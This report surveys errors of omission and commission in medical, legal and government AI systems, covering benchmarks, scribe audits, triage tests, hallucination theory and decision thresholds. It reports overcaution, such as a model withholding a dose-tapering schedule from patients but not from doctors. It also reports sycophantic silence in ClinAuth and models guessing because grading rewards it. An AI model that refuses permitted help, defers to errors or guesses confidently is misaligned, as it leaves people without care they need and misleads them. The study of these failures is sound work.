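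*IatroBench* compares this to defensive medicine. American doctors can be sued for failing to order a test but are rarely sued for ordering an unnecessary one, and 93% of 824 doctors in a Pennsylvania survey said they practised defensively. To look for a similar effect in language models, the benchmark includes 22 pairs of scenarios that describe the same clinical problem, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's.

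In one pair, the patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left, and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus warned the patient of this danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but in all five answers it refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule in all five.

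Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omission than answers to doctors, on a scale from 0 to 4. With another grader, the difference was 0.22 points. Answers to patients were 13.1 percentage points less likely to include steps that a cautious model might avoid, such as a dosing schedule. The difference for other steps was not statistically significant.

The evidence that lopsided rewards cause this is weaker. The paired questions differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and 14 of the 22 pairs have different reference answers. Claude Opus was also the first grader, so it graded its own answers. The second grader found a gap of only 0.06 for Claude Opus, compared with 0.83 for Meta's Llama 4. The gap did not grow with the amount of safety training a model had received, although five models are too few to settle the question. The scenarios had triggered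 caution in at least four models in earlier trials, so the figures do not apply to ordinary medical questions.

The benchmark gives clearer evidence that grading can overlook omissions. The first grader found some omission harm in 551 of the answers that both graders scored, and the second scored 477 of these as zero. Two doctors who used the second grader's rubric agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. The problem lay in the rubric, which capped the penalty for a refusal at 1 point out of 4 if it referred the patient to help they could get.

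A model may also stay silent to avoid contradicting someone. *ClinAuth* simulates a hospital in which a senior doctor proposes a treatment and the model controls access to the patient's record. Over 20,000 simulations, leading models allowed fatal errors in 37.33% of the harmful cases and refused correct treatments in 17.08% of the other cases. The study attributes the silence to training methods that encourage models to agree with people, and the wrongful refusals to other training methods.

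### NOHARM

The most detailed evidence on omissions in medical advice comes from NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM*. The first version (December 2025) covered 31 language models, and omissions made up 76.6% of the errors it counted, according to *IatroBench*. The 2026 version covers 45 language models and adds four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Its main analysis compares those tools with 20 of the models.

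Wu and colleagues built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They started with 4,356 written consultations from 2023 and 2024, in which doctors at Stanford Health Care had asked specialists for advice. Three doctors picked 149 candidates, and specialists approved 100, ten from each of ten specialties. The team altered details so that nobody could identify the patients.
2. Eight language models suggested appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. This gave 17,278 suggestions, which the team merged into 4,249 management options.
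3. Three doctors independently rated every option from 1 to 9, making 12,747 ratings. For appropriate and inappropriate options, the three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

The rating determines what counts as an error and how serious it is:

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The answer should recommend the action | Omission, if the answer leaves it out | Mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9 |
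| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The answer should not recommend the action | Commission, if the answer recommends it | Mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, one rated 9 (weight 24), one rated 8 (weight 8) and two rated 7 (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 34. An answer that omits only the action rated 9 includes three of the four, but its weighted recall is 10/34, or 29%. If it recommends nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%.

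Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Nearly every model had lower recall than precision. The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. Asking for complete answers improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because developers had already tuned the tools' instructions.

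For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser makes no errors of commission, but its omissions could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model's advice.

They also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors who were not specialists in the relevant fields. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better with access to AI but still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and GPT-5.4's own answers.

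The figures measure potential harm on selected cases, not injuries to patients. The automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would not consider part of the question. The list of options may also be incomplete. It began with suggestions from eight language models, so if all of them omitted an action, the benchmark might not penalise other models for omitting it.

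### Omissions in clinical notes

An AI scribe's task is narrower than a consultant's, because everything the note should contain is in the conversation. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes sentence by sentence. A language model had written the notes from 25 mock consultations, using 18 set-ups. The doctors found that 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained invented or distorted information, and that the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

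The two percentages have different denominators, so the raw counts give a better comparison. The notes averaged about 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones each. Hallucinations were more likely to be serious, since 44% could have changed the diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still more serious ones, 286 compared with 84.

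The number of serious omissions depended heavily on the model's instructions. A prompt that asked for all important negative findings, along with other changes, reduced serious omissions from 24 to 10 in a set of 25 notes. When another set-up made the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, serious omissions rose from 24 to 47 and serious hallucinations from 4 to 25.

In notes drafted by scribes in real clinics, omissions were also more common than hallucinations, but the gap was smaller. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors rated 356 draft notes from their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Dangerous errors of the two kinds were about equally common, with omissions in 7 notes and hallucinations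 in 9. The doctors usually rated a note from memory a few hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of the details the scribe left out.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. The researchers ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One AI model proposed possible errors. That model and one from another developer then reviewed the proposals separately and rejected any that were open to reasonable dispute, and a third model settled disagreements. The reviews confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes.

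Much of that difference may come from the method. When Fox and colleagues replaced one reviewer's strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A strict reviewer can dismiss many omissions by reasoning that a concise note need not mention everything. The audits' results are closer when we count notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor reports 18%.

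Clinicians leave things out too. For a related benchmark, Fox, Markham and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the same consultations (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections of notes, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. AI scribes may still do worse on average. The American College of Physicians' *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study in which AI notes scored lower than human ones, and thoroughness was among their weakest points.

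### Missed emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Recommending less urgent care than the patient needs (under-triage) is an error of omission, while recommending more urgent care than the patient needs (over-triage) is an error of commission. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 prompts. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency prompts (51.6%) by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the nonurgent prompts.

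The 64 emergency prompts were variations on only four case descriptions, each of either a severe asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one asthma answer, the tool described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test, the tool missed none of 128 textbook emergencies, including strokes and severe allergic reactions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few extreme cases. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that the tool fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing.

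Irrelevant information could also suppress a warning. One description was of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions of this description without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 that included normal results.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models, without the variations. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, which restricted the answer to one of four letters, 21% when the patient wrote naturally but the model still had to choose a letter, and 50% when the model answered freely. In every free answer that counted as a miss, the model had recommended same-day care. The scale has no category between "emergency department now" and "within 24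 to 48 hours", so the graders chose the less urgent one. In an earlier test with another asthma case, three models chose the emergency letter at most 24% of the time but always recommended emergency care in their own words. The 51.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such tools miss emergencies in general, though it remains a fair description of ChatGPT Health on that test.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches medical literature. OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health but over-triaged at a similar rate, so a high rate of false alarms does not by itself prevent misses. Other evidence comes from smaller studies and older tools. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* tested three systems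 on calls from cancer patients, and *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies of tools for general practice.

| Source | System | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 51.6% of emergencies | 64.8% of nonurgent cases |
| Jia and colleagues | OpenEvidence | 12.5% of emergencies | 68.0% of nonurgent cases |
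| *Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* | OpenEvidence | 10% of all cases | 20% of all cases |
| *Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* | ChatGPT | 5% of all cases | 15% of all cases |
| *AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* | Several tools | 2% to 17.2% | 8% to 29% |

The rates in the lower three rows cover cases of every urgency, so they can't be compared with those in the first two. None of the three systems in the cancer study sent a high-risk patient home without urgent evaluation. The review found no report of serious harm that researchers attributed to AI triage.

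Newer models still have this problem. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models generally recognised cases that needed immediate care. But in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, all three models under-triaged some cases, including GPT-5.5, which did best. A model's reported confidence may not reveal these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence in their answers every time.

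## How do models produce outputs that have no basis?

Many errors of commission come from classifiers that rely on a cue with no lasting connection to what they should detect. Others come from language models that complete a statement their training gave them no information about. A classifier's false alarm looks the same as a true one, and a language model's invented citation can include a plausible court, year and page number.

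### Spurious correlations

A correlation is spurious when a feature predicts the label in the training data but would not predict it elsewhere. Relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. The made-up diagnostic model that put all its weight on whether a doctor had ordered a blood test is a simple example.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A model trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

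The first figure was high partly because the hospital was a good predictor of pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied about 14,500 images with pneumonia and 27,900 without, and NIH about 1,350 with and 110,800 without. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would put 92% of the pneumonia images in the upper group but only 20% of the others, for an AUC of about 0.86. A network could easily learn this rule, because hospitals differ in their scanners and in the markings they print on images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

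This can cause false alarms at a new hospital. The odds of pneumonia were 0.342/0.658, or about 0.52, at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988, or about 0.012, at NIH. Suppose a shadow on the lung doubles the odds. A model that correctly combines the shadow with the clue from the scanner will estimate a 51% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 2.4% at NIH. Both estimates are reasonable at those hospitals. But if a third hospital has scanners like Mount Sinai's and as little pneumonia as NIH, the model will still estimate 51% there, and most of its alarms will be false.

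Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the mix of training images. When pneumonia was equally common in both sources, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one source as in the other, the network did better on its home data but not in Indiana.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme form of the same problem. Developers in a hurry often took positive images from one collection and negative ones from another, so an image's source almost determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such systems looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. They also warned that testing at another hospital is not enough, because a shortcut may work there too.

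Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative images, that property predicts the label. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. It can only find shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

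Shortcut learning is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and adding data does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 paper on cleaning X-ray data. Large general-purpose models show a related weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took medical questions that were supposed to depend on an image, removed the image, and gave the questions to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The models often still picked the right answer. They must have relied on something in the wording or on similar questions in their training data, and neither would help with a patient whose scan shows something unexpected. Newer models may do better, but a high score on questions like these is still poor evidence that a model has used the image.

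### Why a good predictor invents facts

A language model can state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard's model is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the same model writes a whole sentence about what a named person ate, where and when, the sentence will resemble true ones and will almost certainly be false.

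Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A language model is calibrated, in roughly the same sense, if statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Initial training pushes models toward calibration, because a model that gives some group of statements too much or too little probability could reduce its training error by rescaling those probabilities.

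Suppose the training text mentions ten birthdays: Albert Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's four times, and those of two obscure people once each. The mentions that occur only once make up 2/10 of the total. Alan Turing showed that this share, now called the singleton rate, estimates how much of the subject the sample has missed. If we read on, about 20% of further mentions should concern people who have not yet come up. (Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.)

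To reproduce this, a calibrated model has to state a birthday for someone it has no data on about 20% of the time. Nothing in the text points to any particular date, so it will be wrong in 364 out of 365 of those cases. A model could memorise the birthdays of the two obscure people, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The current version is Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. For facts that follow no pattern, it proves that with a probability of at least 99%

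err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person and ten billion training examples, the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 138.2)/100,000, or 0.0017. The error rate is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0017 − δ, or 19.3% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 0.90, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20% exists in this setting, so the bound could hardly be higher.

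The *Nature* paper derives such results from a link between writing statements and judging them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones drawn from real text and half are random false ones. Use the language model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If V is the number of possible true statements and the judge is wrong about a share j of the mixture, then

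err ≥ 2j − V/E − δ

The judge can accept a false statement or reject a true one, and the proof treats these mistakes separately. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture. If the judge accepts it, the model must produce it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the mixture. A calibrated model produces the statements the judge rejects, taken together, about as often as real text does. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/E, so the true ones can make up at most V/E of the model's output, and the rest of what the model produces from this group is false.

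A model that cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones will also write false ones. This is why models often get obscure dates wrong but rarely misspell words, since spelling has patterns they can learn.

### How far the argument reaches

The bound applies to models after their initial training, before developers adjust them to give better answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated, because "I don't know" rarely appears that often in real text. Later training weakens calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because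 a model can decline to answer.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* supports this. It asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed the answer "NA". Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 92% of the answers described the species anyway. GPT-5 nano, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, had the lowest rate. A made-up name is probably easier to reject than a real person whose birthday is missing, but the wide range shows that how often a model invents an answer depends heavily on its developer.

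The bound does not explain invented references, which are among the most notorious hallucinations. Books, articles and court decisions tend to appear many times in a large body of text, so their singleton rate should be low, and so should the minimum error rate that the bound sets. Errors above that minimum do not contradict the bound, but they need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that it arises because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

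Models make some mistakes because they represent their input poorly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models also repeat errors from their training text, and they can make mistakes on questions unlike anything in it.

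The original bound also depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the bound's limits, separates a stronger version from a weaker one. The stronger version assumes that, on average, no unseen statement is more likely to come up than any other. Without that assumption, the bound falls by roughly K × n/U, where K is the number of facts, n the number of training examples and U the number of unseen statements. For birthdays, K/U is about 1/364, so 73 training examples are enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%. The weaker version therefore gives no useful bound for birthdays in a real training set, and is useful only where false statements vastly outnumber facts, as they do for sentences about who ate what, where and why.

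### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training can teach a model to decline, but leading models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" is certain to score nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

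They then tried a simple remedy on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it declined to answer. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its score with a point deducted for each wrong answer, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers:

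| Model | Right answers | Right, with remedy | Wrong answers | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The remedy removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who chose between versions on accuracy alone would have rejected it.

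Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will be graded. If a wrong answer loses L points, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score, whatever the penalty. Without the remedy, all four models were overconfident enough to score below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

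The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise caution, but not that this is why developers have left the problem unsolved. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that answers, and users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them. Searching for sources before answering does not remove the incentive to guess, because the model still has to guess or decline when the search finds nothing useful. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

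### Results in autumn 2026

Some rankings now count wrong answers separately. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, runs it without giving models a search engine or other help. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on a revised version, from which the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

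The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", and the latest figures differ widely. In November 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59% at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, at 4%.

This doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. The rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

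The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them when it could have declined. Suppose a model with a rate of 59% answers 65 of 100 questions correctly. It gives about 21 wrong answers, because 59% of the remaining 35 is 20.65. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, an older model, has an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators.

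For some models the published figures are enough to work out the full split:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than any other model, and more than four times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model can also get a low hallucination rate without knowing much, by declining to answer nearly every question. On an earlier version of the page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

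Rates from different tests cannot be compared even when they share a name. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimates. Neither figure comes from the AA-Omniscience test.

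The incentives may be starting to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of the firm's main index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on a low hallucination rate. A model can still gain more from a correct answer than from declining to answer, but a wrong guess can now lower its score.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed documents citing cases invented by language models, which are learned systems. In an early American example from 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing invented cases they had believed were real.

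The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 worldwide in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that writes about legal risk from AI.

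The list leaves out most invented citations that nobody noticed. *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. It makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The growth in cases does not show that models have become less reliable, because more people now use them and judges have learned to check citations.

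### Invented passages in transcripts

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, is also a learned model and writes a transcript one piece at a time, much as a language model does, so it can continue with plausible words when the recording contains none. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence. One speaker talked about a boy and an umbrella, and the transcript added that he killed a number of people.

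Whisper was more likely to invent text when recordings had long pauses, which puts people who speak slowly or with difficulty at greater risk. The study used the 2023 version of Whisper and counted false text but did not measure injuries. Such mistakes can be impossible to trace. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that a medical transcription tool based on Whisper deleted the original audio, so doctors could not check the transcript against it.

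### False accusations by benefit systems

Government systems have also led to baseless accusations of fraud and demands for money. The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials who reviewed the high scores were given no explanation for them. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error. The model was only part of the cause, since officials decided what happened next and applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could mean repaying a full year's benefit.

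Michigan's MiDAS system, by contrast, followed rules that people had written. From 2013 to 2015 it compared unemployment claims with employers' records and issued fraud findings, many without human review. The state later re-examined 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. By then it had demanded repayments and penalties from many of the people accused.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also used a handwritten rule. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared while receiving benefits. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose the job, and correctly declare no income in the second half. The rule would assign this person A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, and the government would demand money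 back. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The calculation was not inscrutable, and officials had legal advice before the scheme began that averaging income this way might be unlawful.

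## Does reducing one kind of error increase the other?

Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other if the model is already trained. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient as ill keeps all the existing flags and adds more. Omissions fall if any of the newly flagged patients are ill, and commissions rise if any are healthy. A better model can make fewer errors of both kinds. For models that write text, mathematicians have proved that a similar conflict is sometimes unavoidable, but only in an idealised setting.

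### The cheapest threshold

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and five of them are ill. A model cannot tell them apart, so a fixed threshold flags either all or none. Flagging all of them causes 95 false alarms, and flagging none causes five misses. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the two choices do equal harm, because 5 × 19 = 95.

The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, c_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

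(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If missing an illness is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a patient is 1/20, or 5%. The model should therefore flag a patient with a 6% chance of being ill, even though 94% of such alarms will be false.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. In one example, a bank loses $20 in goodwill when it refuses a legitimate card payment and gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one. It earns 2% of a legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%, but a $50 payment only if the probability is above 23%.

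The rule also works backwards, so a threshold shows how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, the 10% threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, implies a ratio of nine to one.

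All this works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, developers with a calibrated model and a large, representative data set can set the threshold directly from the costs. Some models rank patients well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and for these Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

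Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, measured what happens when the threshold moves. They used a public data set of 569 breast tissue samples, of which 212 were malignant, and tried one type of model with two ways of choosing the threshold. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Aim of the threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
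|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the two errors | 8 | 3 | 96.2% | 98.6% |
| High recall | 2 | 48 | 99.1% | 81.4% |

The second threshold avoided six misses but added 45 false alarms, or 7.5 for each miss avoided. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 19, the second threshold reduces total harm from 155 to 86. If a miss counts as 4, it increases total harm from 35 to 56.

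A model should also do better than no model. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on screening for opioid misuse, compares each model with treating everyone and treating no one. On the breast samples at 19 to 1, flagging everyone would do 357 units of harm and flagging no one would do 4,028. Both thresholds do far less harm than either policy.

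### Rare conditions

Malignant samples made up 37% of that data set, but cancer is much rarer among people who attend screening. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 women have cancer and that the model catches the same share of cancers, and wrongly flags the same share of healthy women, as in the study. The results are then:

| Aim of the threshold | Cancers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
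| Balance between the two errors | 96 | about 83 | 54% |
| High recall | 99 | about 1,331 | 7% |

Recall has not changed, but precision has collapsed because there are now 99 healthy women for every one with cancer. If r is recall, f is the share of healthy people the model flags, and b is the share of people who are ill (the base rate), then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The model's probabilities are also wrong in the new population. Elkan shows how to correct them when the base rate changes from b to b′. In terms of odds, the formula is

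new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

A woman whose estimate was 50% at a base rate of 37.3% has a probability of 1.7% at a base rate of 1%. With a threshold of 5%, the uncorrected model would flag her and the corrected one would not. The correction assumes that the model's inputs have the same distribution among ill people in both populations, and likewise among healthy people. This assumption fails if, for example, the new clinic sees cancers at an earlier stage.

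### Who decides which error is worse?

Data on tumours cannot settle whether a missed cancer is 4 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough based on how bad a mistake would be. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, such as choosing methods and classifying data.

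If developers reported only probabilities, doctors or patients could set the threshold themselves. This would be an improvement in many cases, and the man considering a biopsy could choose for himself, but moving a threshold can't undo earlier choices about the data. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of research on racial bias in police stops. The records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it, and the researchers suggested that a third person's judgement from the licence photograph might be more accurate. The choice between these measures can affect whether the study finds bias, and a wrong finding of "no bias" could prevent a needed reform.

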